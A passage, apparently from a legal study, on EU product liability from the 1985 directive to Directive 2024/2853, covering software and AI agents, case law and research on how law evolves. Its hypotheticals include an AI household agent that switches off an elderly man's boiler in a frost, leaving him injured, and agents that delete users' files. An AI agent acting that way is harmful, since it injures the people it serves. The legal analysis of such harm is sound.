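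She can claim for the cost of treating her hand and the wages she lost. For the sofa she receives €400 under German law, which subtracts the first €500. In some other member states she would receive the whole €900, because their legislatures treated €500 as the minimum for bringing a claim. She gets nothing for the laptop, which is business property, or for the charger itself, which sales law covers. If the fire had happened in June 2024, more than ten years after the charger went on the market, she would have no claim under the directive, even for her hand.

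The defendants' best defence would be that nobody could have known of the danger in 2014. If the charger failed because an insulating plastic breaks down after several years, and chemists discovered this only in 2018, the defence would probably succeed. If a laboratory had published a description of the problem in 2012, the defence would probably fail, though that could depend on how obscure the publication was.

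### Whose knowledge counts

The British Act worded the defence differently from the directive, making it depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability back into negligence, because a producer could win by showing that it had followed the normal practice of its industry.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice agreed with the Commission about the directive but dismissed its case. The Court held that the defence depends on the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time, regardless of industry custom or what the producer itself knew, but that this knowledge must have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, illustrated inaccessible knowledge with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who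 publishes only in Chinese in a local journal. The Court left national judges to work out what "accessible" means. It let the British wording stand because no British court had yet misapplied it and because the Act required judges to follow the directive.

English judges first examined the development-risk defence closely in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), brought by more than a hundred people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus, but for much of the period they had no test for it. Mr Justice Burton held that patients were entitled to expect clean blood, whether or not the suppliers could have avoided the infection. He also rejected the defence, reasoning that it covers dangers nobody knows about, and that a producer that knows of a danger and keeps selling takes the risk, even if it cannot tell which items are affected.

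*Directive 85/374/EEC concerning liability for defective products* (White, 2017) contrasts Burton's ruling with one by a court in Amsterdam, which reached an apparently opposite result about blood infected with HIV. In 2016, in a case about a fractured hip implant, another English High Court judge disagreed with Burton and held that the ease of avoiding a risk can matter. The directive's common text had not prevented courts in different countries, or even in the same country, from interpreting it differently.

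### Full harmonisation

When France finally transposed the directive, it gave victims more than the text required. Suppliers were liable on the same terms as producers, there was no €500 threshold, and a producer lost the development-risk defence if it did not act to prevent harm after a defect appeared. French ministers argued that a country was free to give its consumers more protection.

In *Commission of the European Communities v French Republic* (2002), the European Court of Justice rejected this and held that the directive was a full harmonisation, meaning that national law may be neither weaker nor stricter. The court noted that the directive aimed at equal competition as well as consumer protection and, unlike other consumer directives, did not expressly allow stricter national rules. It also found that the treaty article on which ministers had based the directive allowed no departures.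 The options on farm produce, undiscoverable defects and ceilings on liability were narrow exceptions that did not imply a general freedom to depart from the directive.

On the same day, the Court decided the case of María Victoria González Sánchez, who had caught hepatitis C from a transfusion in Spain and relied on an older Spanish statute that was more favourable to her. Agence Europe's *Advocate General Geelhoed rejects compensation of a Spanish woman* (2001) had reported the Advocate General's view that she must claim under the directive even if it gave her less. The Court agreed that transposing the directive into national law could reduce victims' existing rights.

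The directive preserved claims on other grounds, such as fault or a seller's guarantee against hidden defects, and industry-specific schemes that already existed in 1985. French victims could therefore still use part of their old law. But a country could not keep a second general system of strict liability for defective products, so France had to give up some of the rules its judges had made. France was slow to amend its statute, and in 2006 the Court fined it more than €31,000 for each further day of delay.

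In a later case, the Court considered changes Germany made in 2002 to its strict liability scheme for medicines. It held that amendments even to a protected scheme must respect the directive. It accepted a new right for patients to demand information about side effects, because the directive did not regulate information. The Court was not asked about a second change, a presumption that the drug had caused the injury.

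White calls full harmonisation a backward step for consumers and argues that it stops countries from experimenting. The French rule about acting after a defect appears is a good example of what was lost. That rule, like the German duty to monitor a product after sale, would suit software because a developer can usually repair it remotely. French and German victims can still sue for breach of such a duty, but only if they prove fault.

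### Easier proof

Two later judgments helped claimants without changing the burden of proof. In one, Boston Scientific had discovered that a part in some of its pacemakers could wear out early, with a risk of failure between 0.3 and 0.9 per cent. It warned doctors and offered free replacements. German health insurers had paid for the operations to replace the devices and sued for the cost, although nobody had shown that the particular pacemakers removed were faulty.

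In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the Court held that all products in a series with a potential defect can count as defective. At most nine in every thousand of the pacemakers would have failed because of the defect, but a patient is entitled to expect very high safety from a device on which her life depends. The Court also treated the operation to replace a pacemaker as personal injury. White doubts whether the ruling extends beyond products whose failure could be so serious. If it does, it would make it much easier to prove that software is defective, since every copy of a release has the same fault.

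The second case came from France. A man had the last injection in a course of hepatitis B vaccine in July 1999, showed the first symptoms of multiple sclerosis the following month, and later died. Scientists had not established that the vaccine could cause the disease. French judges were used to inferring causation from circumstances such as the timing and the absence of any family history. In the 2017 *Sanofi Pasteur* judgment, the Court allowed them to continue if the evidence was serious, specific and consistent, but not to adopt a fixed list of facts that would always prove causation, because this would reverse the burden of proof. Critics said the ruling let courts find causation without scientific proof. The Court had reasonably argued that requiring scientific certainty would leave many victims of new drugs with no claim, but a sympathetic judge could easily mistake coincidence for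 evidence.

### Who claimed, and who won

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) found 798 court cases under the directive in the 28 member states between 2000 and 2016, an average of fewer than two a year per country. The annual number rose from 30 to 59. The true total was certainly higher, because public databases are incomplete. The French ones, for example, omitted trial courts' decisions. The evaluation also estimated that only about a third of product disputes went to court and nearly half were settled by direct negotiation.

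Claimants won 476 of the cases, about 60 per cent. People with weak evidence seldom pay a lawyer to go to trial, so this rate does not show that the rules favour victims. The reasons the other claims failed are more informative.

| Reason the claimant lost | Share of lost cases |
|---|---|
| Could not prove the defect | 32% |
| Could not prove that the defect caused the damage | 21% |
| Was partly at fault | 7% |
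| Had not used the damaged property privately | 7% |
| Development-risk defence | 4% |
| Three-year time limit | 4% |

The defence that had delayed agreement for years therefore decided about a dozen cases in seventeen years. Finland and Luxembourg had removed it entirely, Spain for food and medicines, Hungary for medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. The evaluation found only slightly more claims per person in these five countries than in the others. The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, had predicted in a 2004 study for the European Commission that abolishing the defence would lead companies to produce fewer radical innovations and leave some risks uninsurable. But the study relied partly on a survey of companies, which had an interest in keeping the defence. The experience of the five countries suggests that both sides exaggerated the defence's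 importance, though it may also have discouraged claims that never reached court.

The €500 threshold probably stopped more people from claiming. The evaluation reports that in four out of five cases people did not seek compensation because their loss was below it. Only 21 of the claims found, or 3 per cent, were cross-border, although the directive was meant to help the single market.

### Why software stayed in doubt

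The 1985 directive applied to "movables", a word suited to a time when manufacturers sold finished objects and then lost control of them. It was unclear whether the word included computer programs. In 1988 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that it did, but such an answer does not bind a court. Judges had little difficulty with programs that ran inside a machine, because they could treat the machine as defective. The doubt concerned programs sold on their own, especially downloads.

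One reason no court settled the question is that the directive usually did not cover the kind of harm software caused. A faulty accounting program costs a business money or destroys its records, and the directive covered neither. Even if a court had accepted the agent that wiped the physiotherapist's files as a product, she would have lost because she used the files for work. The 2018 evaluation found a single case in which the claimant sought compensation only for lost data. In that case, a Bulgarian whose external hard disk had failed claimed about €800 but could not prove that the data had ever been on it.

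The directive also judged a product at the moment when the producer put it into circulation, and a producer could escape liability if the defect arose later. A program that its maker updates every month, or that learns from use, has no single such moment. Consumer groups wanted a revision. Businesses replied that the directive was neutral between technologies and that changes would be premature, and most governments wanted evidence of real problems first. That demand was somewhat circular, since victims whose claims fell outside the directive had little reason to bring the lawsuits that would have provided the evidence.

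The Court came closest to deciding whether the directive covers software in 2021. An Austrian newspaper published by KRONE-Verlag had printed a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice, which was a service, and not in the printed paper. Some lawyers inferred that software was also information on a physical medium and so outside the directive. The inference is weak, because a program controls a machine directly, while a reader has to decide to follow a column's advice, but a cautious lawyer could not rule it out.

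### One text in many countries

The common text let exporters learn one set of rules, and most companies and public bodies that answered the Commission's consultation considered this a strong advantage. Victims in countries whose courts had never moved beyond negligence gained a claim without having to bring a test case. Legislatures in Australia, Asia and South America also borrowed from the directive.

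White's main doubt is whether the single market needed full harmonisation, since American states trade freely under different liability rules. The Commission also had no data in 1976 to support its claim about distorted competition, and cross-border cases since then have been too rare to provide any. Companies may have benefited from the uniformity without being sued, but nobody has measured this.

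The agreement's drawback was that the text was hard to change. The Commission had to review it every five years, and for decades it recommended leaving the main rules alone. In that time legislators made only one change, extending the directive to farm produce in 1999 after a series of food scares. The Court could have updated the text through interpretation, but few cases reached it. It first answered a national court's question about the directive sixteen years after adoption, and White counted nine such answers by 2017.

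In 1976 the Commission declined to define "put into circulation" because it thought the phrase was self-explanatory, but the Court later had to interpret it three times. One of these cases concerned a child who became severely disabled after a vaccination in 1992. His lawyers sued the manufacturer's English subsidiary by mistake and tried to substitute the parent company after the ten-year limit had passed. English courts asked the Court about this twice. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court ruled that he could not make the substitution, so he lost his claim under the Act without any court deciding whether the vaccine had harmed him.

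### Speed, predictability and reach after 1985

Britain took twenty-six years from the withdrawal of thalidomide in 1961 to bring strict liability into force, and France's statute took thirty-six. American courts moved much faster once they had section 402A to copy, but five states never adopted it, while every member of the Community eventually had to transpose the directive. Britain's timing was closer to Germany's than to Ireland's, although Britain shares a legal tradition with Ireland and not with Germany.

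The directive's fixed numbers were its most predictable part, although even the €500 threshold ended up with two meanings. Lawyers knew much less about its central idea, what makes a product defective. The Court of Justice did not rule on that question until thirty years after the directive was adopted, and English judges were still disagreeing about it then. Britain left the Union in 2020 and its courts can no longer refer questions to the Court of Justice, so they must settle the meaning of "defective" with few cases of their own.

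The directive's open wording about expected safety adapted well to pacemakers, vaccines and infected blood, but its narrower terms, "movables" and "private use", adapted badly. Judges could not extend those terms as freely as French judges had extended article 1384, because the Court of Justice insisted on one meaning for every country. Legislators had to replace the directive to cover software clearly. The old directive will still govern products that went on the market before 9 December 2026, and victims of those products will be able to bring claims under it until 2036.

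## The 2024 European directive and its treatment of software and AI

Directive 2024/2853 settles the question that the horseradish case left open. It treats both downloaded programs and AI agents as products. The physiotherapist would still lose under the directive, because she kept her files for work.

### From evaluation to national statutes

The European Commission's 2018 evaluation left the doubt about software unresolved. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a replacement directive. It also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which it later withdrew. The European Parliament approved the replacement on 12 March 2024, and Parliament and the Council signed it on 23 October. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force on 8 December 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to transpose it.

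The legislators negotiated the 2024 directive in two years, compared with nine for the 1985 directive. They no longer needed every government's consent because they based the new directive on a treaty article that lets a large majority of governments decide together with Parliament.

Germany transposed the directive before the deadline of 9 December 2026. Its justice ministry published a draft on 11 September 2025 (Berater-Magazin, 2025), and the cabinet adopted it on 17 December (McDermott, *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*, 2026). The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the act on 8 October 2026, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. In Austria, the government had still not introduced a bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The ministry's draft had reached parliament only on 23 October, and consultation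 had closed on 12 November.

The delay matters because a directive binds states and does not by itself give one private person a claim against another. If a faulty app injures an Austrian in January 2027, before parliament has passed the new law, and parliament does not later backdate it, she will have to rely on the Austrian act of 1988, which defines a product as a tangible thing. She might be able to sue the state over the delay, but few injured people would want to.

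The new directive keeps full harmonisation, so national legislators argued mostly about wording. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, complained in *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) that the ministry had used a vague term for a manufacturer's agreement to a modification where the directive has "authorises or consents". The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, wanted the act to make clear that fitters and repairers do not normally count as manufacturers. Austria's draft closes a one-day gap between the old and new directives. The new directive applies to products supplied after 9 December 2026 and the old one to products supplied before that date, so neither literally covers a product first sold on 9 December. The Austrian draft covers everything supplied after 8 December.

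### What counts as a product, and who counts as its manufacturer

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) now includes software by name in its definition of a product, alongside electricity, raw materials and the files that drive 3D printers. Software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet for a monthly fee. The recitals, which are numbered explanations that precede the articles and guide judges without binding them, add that AI systems are software and that their providers are manufacturers.

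The directive's recitals also state that information is not a product, which fits the Court of Justice's ruling on the newspaper column. E-books, media files and bare source code are therefore not covered. This distinction will be hard to apply to chatbots. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, its developer can argue that the harm came from information, and the victim can argue that it came from a program that should never have produced that advice. The developer of an agent that switches off a boiler could hardly make the same argument, because the agent acted rather than gave information.

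The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts code on a public site is not liable, but a company that builds the code into its own product is liable for the code's defects. Software is commercial if the supplier charges for it, or takes personal data and uses it for more than improving security or compatibility. It is unclear whether the exemption covers companies that publish an AI model's weights for free, since they often do so to attract paying customers. Januschewsky, who builds software for a small Austrian business, thinks that a commercial connection should matter more than whether the software is free. The directive's definition of supply, which covers products provided "in return for payment or free of charge", supports that reading.

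Januschewsky also assumes that the law doesn't cover tools a business keeps to itself. That is right for an accountant who drafts letters with ChatGPT but doubtful for a firm that writes its own agent, because the directive treats a person who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer and counts the first commercial use as putting it into service. If the architects had built the agent themselves, they could have been liable as its manufacturer to anyone it injured. It is harder to say whether a developer's internal tests count as a commercial use.

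### Control after sale

Under the new directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through a third party. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers might therefore never give up control.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other circumstances, the product's ability to learn after sale, the other products it will foreseeably work with, and its cybersecurity. The most important passage for agents is a recital, under which a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A recital cannot relieve the victim of showing a defect, but this one makes it hard for a developer to argue that the public should expect a learning system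 to behave unpredictably. A notice that the agent can make mistakes would not help the developer either, because a warning cannot make a defective product safe.

A manufacturer can no longer escape liability by showing that the defect arose after sale if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or a substantial modification within its control. The same applies if the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety. Manufacturers have no duty to keep issuing updates, but one that could have supplied the missing update cannot rely on the defect having arisen after sale. A manufacturer is not liable if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. German courts had already required manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but held them liable only if they were at fault.

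The development-risk defence survives in a tighter form. It now depends on the state of knowledge "at the time" of supply "or during the period" of the manufacturer's control. Although a manufacturer might read the "or" as letting it choose the earlier date, the recitals first describe the defence by reference to the period of control alone. A developer that supplies an agent in 2027 and still controls it in 2030 therefore probably cannot rely on what researchers did not know in 2027. A member state may keep an existing rule that abolishes the defence. It may also abolish the defence for further categories of product, in principle including AI agents, if it can show a public interest and notifies the Commission.

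Claims expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after twenty-five if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the period, and an update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. Where safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. A developer that foresees most later changes in that assessment may therefore avoid restarting the period.

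### Who is liable along the chain

The companies liable under the 1985 directive remain liable, and the new directive adds others. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the victim can claim from its authorised representative in Europe as well as from the importer. If there is neither, the victim can claim from the company that stores, packs and dispatches the goods. A shop becomes liable itself unless it names one of these businesses or its own supplier within one month, whereas the 1985 directive allowed a reasonable time. The same rule applies to an online marketplace that lets an ordinary customer believe it is the seller.

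Cardozo left open whether an injured driver could sue the maker of a wheel. Under the directive she can, and the developer of an AI model inside another firm's product can be sued in the same way. The developer is not liable if it proves that the other firm's design or instructions caused the defect. A software company with few employees and a small turnover can also agree with the firm that uses its code that the firm will not seek reimbursement from it for compensation paid to a victim, but this does not affect the victim's claim.

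This list does not include the user. An agent can work as intended and still do harm because its user gave it a reckless task or too many permissions, and national fault rules govern that case. The directive therefore offers little guidance on how to divide responsibility between a person and the machine they instruct, which Yao earlier regarded as the central question.

### Evidence and presumptions

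The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Most claims that failed under the old directive did so on the defect or the causal link, so the legislators mainly changed the rules on those two points.

If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets by closing a hearing or allowing redactions, and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when it is a log with a million lines. The defendant may have to compile its data into new documents. It can also ask for the claimant's evidence.

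A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant did not disclose the evidence it had to disclose.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, including a rule that it must keep logs.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link. In complex cases, if the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, the causal link or both after disclosure, she need only show that whatever she has such difficulty proving is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and adds that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works or why its workings make proof difficult. The defendant can rebut every presumption.

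The fallback helps claimants more in some countries than in others. German judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact, which is a high standard, so allowing claimants to show only a likelihood is a real concession. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, and "likely" may mean much the same thing. The same rule will therefore probably make more difference in civil-law courts than in the Union's common-law ones.

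### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim. PocketOS is a company, so it could recover nothing under it for its deleted database.

The directive covers death, personal injury and damage to property, unless the victim used the property exclusively for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised and certified damage to psychological health that affects the victim's general state of health. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data, but only if the victim did not use the data for professional purposes at all. It therefore covers a laptop used for both work and family films, but not a file used for both purposes. The legislators justified the stricter rule for data by the risk of too many lawsuits. A victim who can restore her files from a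 backup at no cost has lost nothing, and leaks of personal data fall under data protection law.

The directive removes the €500 threshold and the option to cap total liability. Compensation covers all financial losses resulting from covered damage, such as wages lost during an illness. It also covers pain and suffering as far as national law allows.

The directive does not cover money lost without any such damage. An agent that books the wrong flight or sells shares at the bottom of the market causes pure economic loss, which the legislators explicitly excluded along with discrimination and invasion of privacy. One reason is that a product's defectiveness depends on whether it is safe, while a product that merely does its job badly has traditionally been a matter for the contract between buyer and seller. Another is the old fear of endless claims, since a single faulty release could cost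 millions of customers small sums on the same day.

This reasoning is weaker for AI agents than for ordinary products such as kettles. An agent that handles money will probably lose some, and the customer rarely negotiates the contract that is supposed to protect her. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves the losses of its AI agent with the customer. The directive overrides such terms for injuries but leaves them to national law for lost money. A third party whose money an agent loses may have neither a contract nor a claim under the directive.

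### A cold house

Emil, a 78-year-old retired teacher, lives alone in a house near Leipzig. In January 2029 he has a household agent connected to his boiler. A Munich company sells the agent under its own brand, and it is built on an American developer's model. His son set it up and told it to keep the energy bill down. On a night when the temperature drops to eleven degrees below zero, the agent shuts off the boiler while electricity is expensive and never turns it back on. Emil wakes up confused from the cold, falls on the stairs and breaks his hip. Later a pipe bursts over his study.

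Emil begins with his hospital records and the boiler's history, which shows that a command from the agent switched it off at ten past one. That should make the claim plausible, so the court orders the company to produce the agent's logs and the standing instructions the company gave the model. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect, and Emil does not have to prove one.

If the company complies, and the logs show that the agent planned to restart the boiler at five but did not, and nobody can explain why, Emil can first argue that leaving a house unheated in a hard frost is an obvious malfunction. The legislators' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, the kind of accident that injured Gladys Escola. The company would reply that the agent was doing what the son had asked. If the judge finds the malfunction less than obvious, Emil can use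 the rule for complex cases, which requires him to show only that a defect was likely. Expert testimony that any sensible design would include a minimum temperature would probably be enough.

Hypothermia is an expected result of a heating failure, so the court can presume that link. For the broken hip, a doctor may have to confirm that cold makes old people unsteady. The ordinary presumption of causation applies once it "has been established" that the product is defective, and a court will have to decide whether a merely presumed defect qualifies. The complex-case rule avoids this problem because it lets the court presume both defect and causation.

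The company can rebut all this by proving, for instance, that the boiler's pump had failed on its own and would not have restarted anyway. It cannot avoid liability by showing that the agent picked up the habit after sale. It also cannot rely on the son's instruction having contributed, because a third party's conduct does not reduce what the victim receives. Emil's carelessness could reduce his compensation if he ignored an alarm while he could still think clearly. He can claim the full amount from the Munich company. If he sues the American developer as well, it will argue that the missing minimum temperature was a fault in the Munich company's design, not in the model.

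| Emil's loss | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital bills, and pain from the hip | Yes | Personal injury, and German law compensates pain |
| Anxiety that a psychiatrist diagnoses and treats | Yes, if it affects his general health | Medically recognised psychological harm |
| Soaked carpet worth €300 | Yes, in full | Private property, with no threshold |
| Laptop he used for family letters and paid tutoring | Yes | Not exclusively professional property |
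| Cost of recovering family photographs from its disk | Yes | Private data |
| Cost of recovering his tutoring records | No | Data used for work |
| €900 wasted on a tariff the agent had signed him up to | No | Pure economic loss |
| The agent itself | No | The defective product |

### Industry's objections

German business associations opposed the act at each stage. The DIHK (2025), which represents the chambers of commerce, called the extension to software and AI a central risk for German industry and wanted the scope drawn as narrowly as possible. Full harmonisation left the Bundestag little room to narrow the scope, so the associations needed to make that argument in Brussels before 2024.

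Most of the other objections concerned evidence. According to heise online's *Update for liability law*, the electrical and machinery manufacturers feared having to reveal source code and design data, while the DIHK and the German Bar Association thought the presumptions effectively reversed the burden of proof. Bitkom complained that it was unclear how long a company would be liable for updates. The DIHK (2026) later asked for stronger procedural safeguards for trade secrets. The BDI, the federation of German industry, also objected to the loss of liability ceilings, according to its entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2026).

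The fear for trade secrets has some basis, because German procedure has never given opponents much access to a company's files, and the protection depends on how carefully each judge applies it. The complaint about the burden of proof goes too far. In a complex case, a claimant must still get what disclosure she can and persuade the court that a defect or causal link was likely, and a company with good records can answer her. Bitkom is right that the directive gives no number of years for updates, though the ten-year limit sets an outer boundary for each version. Most member states managed for decades without a cap on liability.

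Justice minister Stefanie Hubig had defended the wider scope when the ministry published its draft. Berater-Magazin reported her saying that it should make no difference to consumers' claims whether a faulty AI or a loose screw had caused the damage. Consumer organisations thought the directive too cautious, and BEUC, their European umbrella group, had wanted producers to bear the burden of proof outright and to lose the development-risk defence. The two sides were still arguing in October 2026, by then over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quoted a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The remark is fair about injuries, which the directive already covers, but it does not help decide who should pay when an agent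 loses money, which is where a further law would make the most difference. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the remaining gaps with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many firms that build an AI system.

### Measured against the old directive

The legislators took thirty-eight years if the count runs from the Commission's 1988 answer about software to December 2026, and eight if it starts from the 2018 evaluation. The law arrived almost as soon as AI agents began to do noticeable damage, mainly because its drafters had been trying to solve an older problem. Legislators working on agents alone would probably not have finished by now. Germany and Austria share a legal tradition, so tradition does not explain why only one of them was ready.

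Lawyers can rely on the directive's fixed parts, such as the ten- and twenty-five-year limits, the one-month deadline for shops and the express inclusion of software. They cannot yet say how difficult proof must be before it is "excessive", or when a malfunction is "obvious". Nicolas (2026) observes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the practical effect on faulty apps will become clear only with the first judgments. Those judgments should be easier to find than the old ones were, because member states must publish final decisions of their appeal courts and the Commission must collect them in a public database. The Commission must also report on how the law is working by December 2030 and every five years after that.

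The directive's rules most likely to outlast present technology are those that apply to any kind of product. A manufacturer is liable for what it can still change, a court can order it to disclose its records, and a victim faced with a system too complex to explain need only show what probably happened. These rules would have worked for Teffaine's boiler and should work for whatever replaces today's language models. The rule on substantial modification is less likely to last, because it assumes that a product has versions and that somebody can tell when one ends, which may not be true of an agent that learns every day. The distinction between information and software is also vulnerable, as programs increasingly combine the two.

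The directive's limits on compensable damage are the part most likely to become outdated. They are based on unsafe products that burned people or broke their belongings, whereas a misbehaving AI agent will more often wrongly delete data, buy or sell things, or sign contracts. Courts cannot remove these limits as the technology changes, because the legislators wrote them as a closed list.

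## Research on how fast and how consistently judges and legislatures change the law

By the end of the 1990s, consumers injured by defective products could claim compensation without proving carelessness in most American states and throughout the European Union. The law had slowly settled on roughly one rule. Economists and lawyers have used models, counts of American decisions and comparisons between countries to study whether law usually improves and settles like this. Their results suggest that product liability was unusually orderly.

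### Why bad rules might die out

In 1973 Richard Posner, a Chicago law professor who later became a federal judge, argued that judge-made law tends to be efficient. An efficient liability rule gives people a reason to take a precaution whenever it costs less than the harm it prevents. Posner thought judges had personal and career reasons to favour such rules. In 1977 the economist Paul Rubin and the Yale professor George Priest separately argued that the law could become more efficient even if judges do not care about efficiency. Inefficient rules cause larger losses, they reasoned, so people litigate them more often and courts get more chances to replace them.

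Suppose a safeguard against wrongful deletion costs an AI developer $30 a year per customer and prevents an average of $100 of harm. Victims lose $100 if the law frees the developer from liability, while the developer loses only the $30 it spends on the safeguard if the law makes it liable. Because the bad rule causes larger losses, fewer of the people it harms settle.

In a hypothetical example, a hundred states all start with the bad rule. Each year, there is a 20 per cent chance that litigants will challenge the rule in a state's highest court if the state has the bad rule, but only a 5 per cent chance if it has the good one. The judges decide by tossing a coin, so on average 10 per cent of the states with the bad rule switch to the good one each year, and 2.5 per cent of those with the good rule switch back. Once eighty states have the good rule, equal numbers switch each way, although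 no judge was trying to improve the law.

The first forty states take about five years to switch. If lawsuits are ten times rarer, those switches take fifty-five years, though the balance is still eighty to twenty. The privity rule may therefore have lasted ninety years in England partly because there were too few appeals, which injured workers could seldom afford.

Zywicki, a law professor at George Mason University, objects that the argument explains the demand for new rules but neglects the conditions under which judges supply them. The encyclopedia survey *Judge Made Law* concludes that evolutionary models have been useful but have not shown why case law would become efficient, and that in some newer models lawyers seeking fees make the law worse. It also covers Gillian Hadfield's point that judges see a biased sample of cases. For example, if a liability rule drives a careful company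 out of a market, that company never appears in court to challenge it.

### Judges who lean one way

Modelling judges as coin-tossers is unrealistic, since real judges often sympathise with one side. In a 2007 model, the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer assumed that judges want to move the law in the direction they favour but cannot ignore precedent. The judges in the model therefore distinguish earlier cases by using facts that the earlier courts had not considered.

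Suppose strangers bring 300 claims over files that AI agents deleted. The best rule would make the developer liable in the 200 cases where the agent acted without asking its user, but not in the 100 where it asked and the user approved. The first judge sympathises with victims and holds developers liable for every deletion, so 100 claims are decided wrongly. The second judge sympathises with developers. She cannot overrule the precedent, but she distinguishes it and holds that a developer is not liable if its software gave the user any notice at all. This correctly excuses the developer in the 100 approved deletions, but wrongly excuses it in 40 others, where the notice was one line on a setup screen. Under the new rule, 40 claims are decided wrongly instead of 100, even though the second judge was as biased as the first.

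If the second judge could overrule the precedent, she might hold that developers are never liable and decide 200 claims wrongly. The next judge who sympathised with victims would restore the first rule, and the law would alternate between a rule that produces 100 mistakes and one that produces 200. In *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, a companion paper, Gennaioli and Shleifer find that courts free to overrule produce unstable rules that rarely become efficient, even when people bring more lawsuits against bad rules.

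Gennaioli and Shleifer claim only that distinguishing improves the law on average. If the second judge had also sympathised with victims, she would probably have left the first rule alone. The law improves because judges with different sympathies decide cases in turn, and each has to rely on a new fact to change the rule. Cardozo did much the same in 1916, when he narrowed the saw and boiler cases by relying on facts about the buyers.

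### A test on 461 decisions

Posner later helped to test his own theory. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, searched for every American state appeal decision between 1970 and 2005 that applied the rule against compensating pure economic loss to a construction dispute, and found 461. The rule stops a homeowner, for example, from suing the builder in tort for the cost of refitting badly fitted windows. The study focused on construction because the industry is similar in every state and changed little over the period, so a rule that was efficient in one place and year should have been efficient in the others.

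For each decision, the researchers recorded whether the court had applied the rule or made an exception. They separated exceptions that most states accept, such as fraud, from disputed ones that another court had rejected on similar facts. If judges were gradually finding the best rule, the disputed exceptions should have disappeared.

| What the court did | Decisions | Share of all decisions | At least one judge dissented |
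|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule | 290 | 63% | 12% |
| Made a widely accepted exception | 114 | 25% | 9% |
| Made a disputed exception | 57 | 12% | 19% |

The disputed exceptions became rarer until the mid-1990s, when they accounted for about a tenth of decisions, and then became more common again, even when the parties had a written contract. Niblett and his co-authors note that if they had done the study ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. Apparent agreement in other fields, including product liability, may also be temporary.

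Region, economic growth, the way states choose judges and the judges' politics did not explain the differences between states. Courts made exceptions in 53 per cent of cases in California and 16 per cent in New York. Colorado's courts let homeowners sue builders in tort, while those in neighbouring Utah refused on similar facts. The US Supreme Court strongly endorsed the rule in a 1986 shipping case, but the decision did not bind state courts and did not speed up convergence. Sympathy played some part, as courts made disputed exceptions in 18 per cent of cases where a weaker party, such as a homeowner, sued a stronger one, and in 7 per cent where both sides were strong.

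Courts in states with more cases made fewer disputed exceptions, and a state's first ten decisions contained more of them than its later ones. If the same holds for AI agents, a court's early rulings are likely to be its least reliable, and a small state may take decades to hear enough cases for its rulings to improve.

The study offers less evidence about accidents between strangers. In all but 11 cases the claimant had a contract with the defendant or could have had one, so the authors had good reason to think that contract law should settle the dispute. The physiotherapist, by contrast, could not have negotiated with the architects whose agent wiped her files. Courts also kept to the rule and its accepted exceptions in 88 per cent of cases, so a lawyer who knew a state's decisions could often predict the next one. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the states will not all reach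 one good rule than that case law within a state is unpredictable.

### Whether common-law countries adapt better

The best-known evidence for the common law comes from finance research. In 1998 Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny scored the laws of 49 countries by how well they protected investors. On average, countries whose law came from England protected investors most and those whose law came from France protected them least. Countries with German or Scandinavian law fell in between.

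In 2003 Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine tested two explanations for why common law might help financial markets grow: it may protect owners better against the state, or it may adapt faster to what businesses need. They measured adaptability using lawyers' answers to an international survey of court procedure, which covered whether judges base decisions on earlier cases and whether a judgment must rest on a statute rather than on general fairness. Countries that gave judges more freedom had larger credit and stock markets, while measures of the state's power over its judges explained little of the difference in market size.

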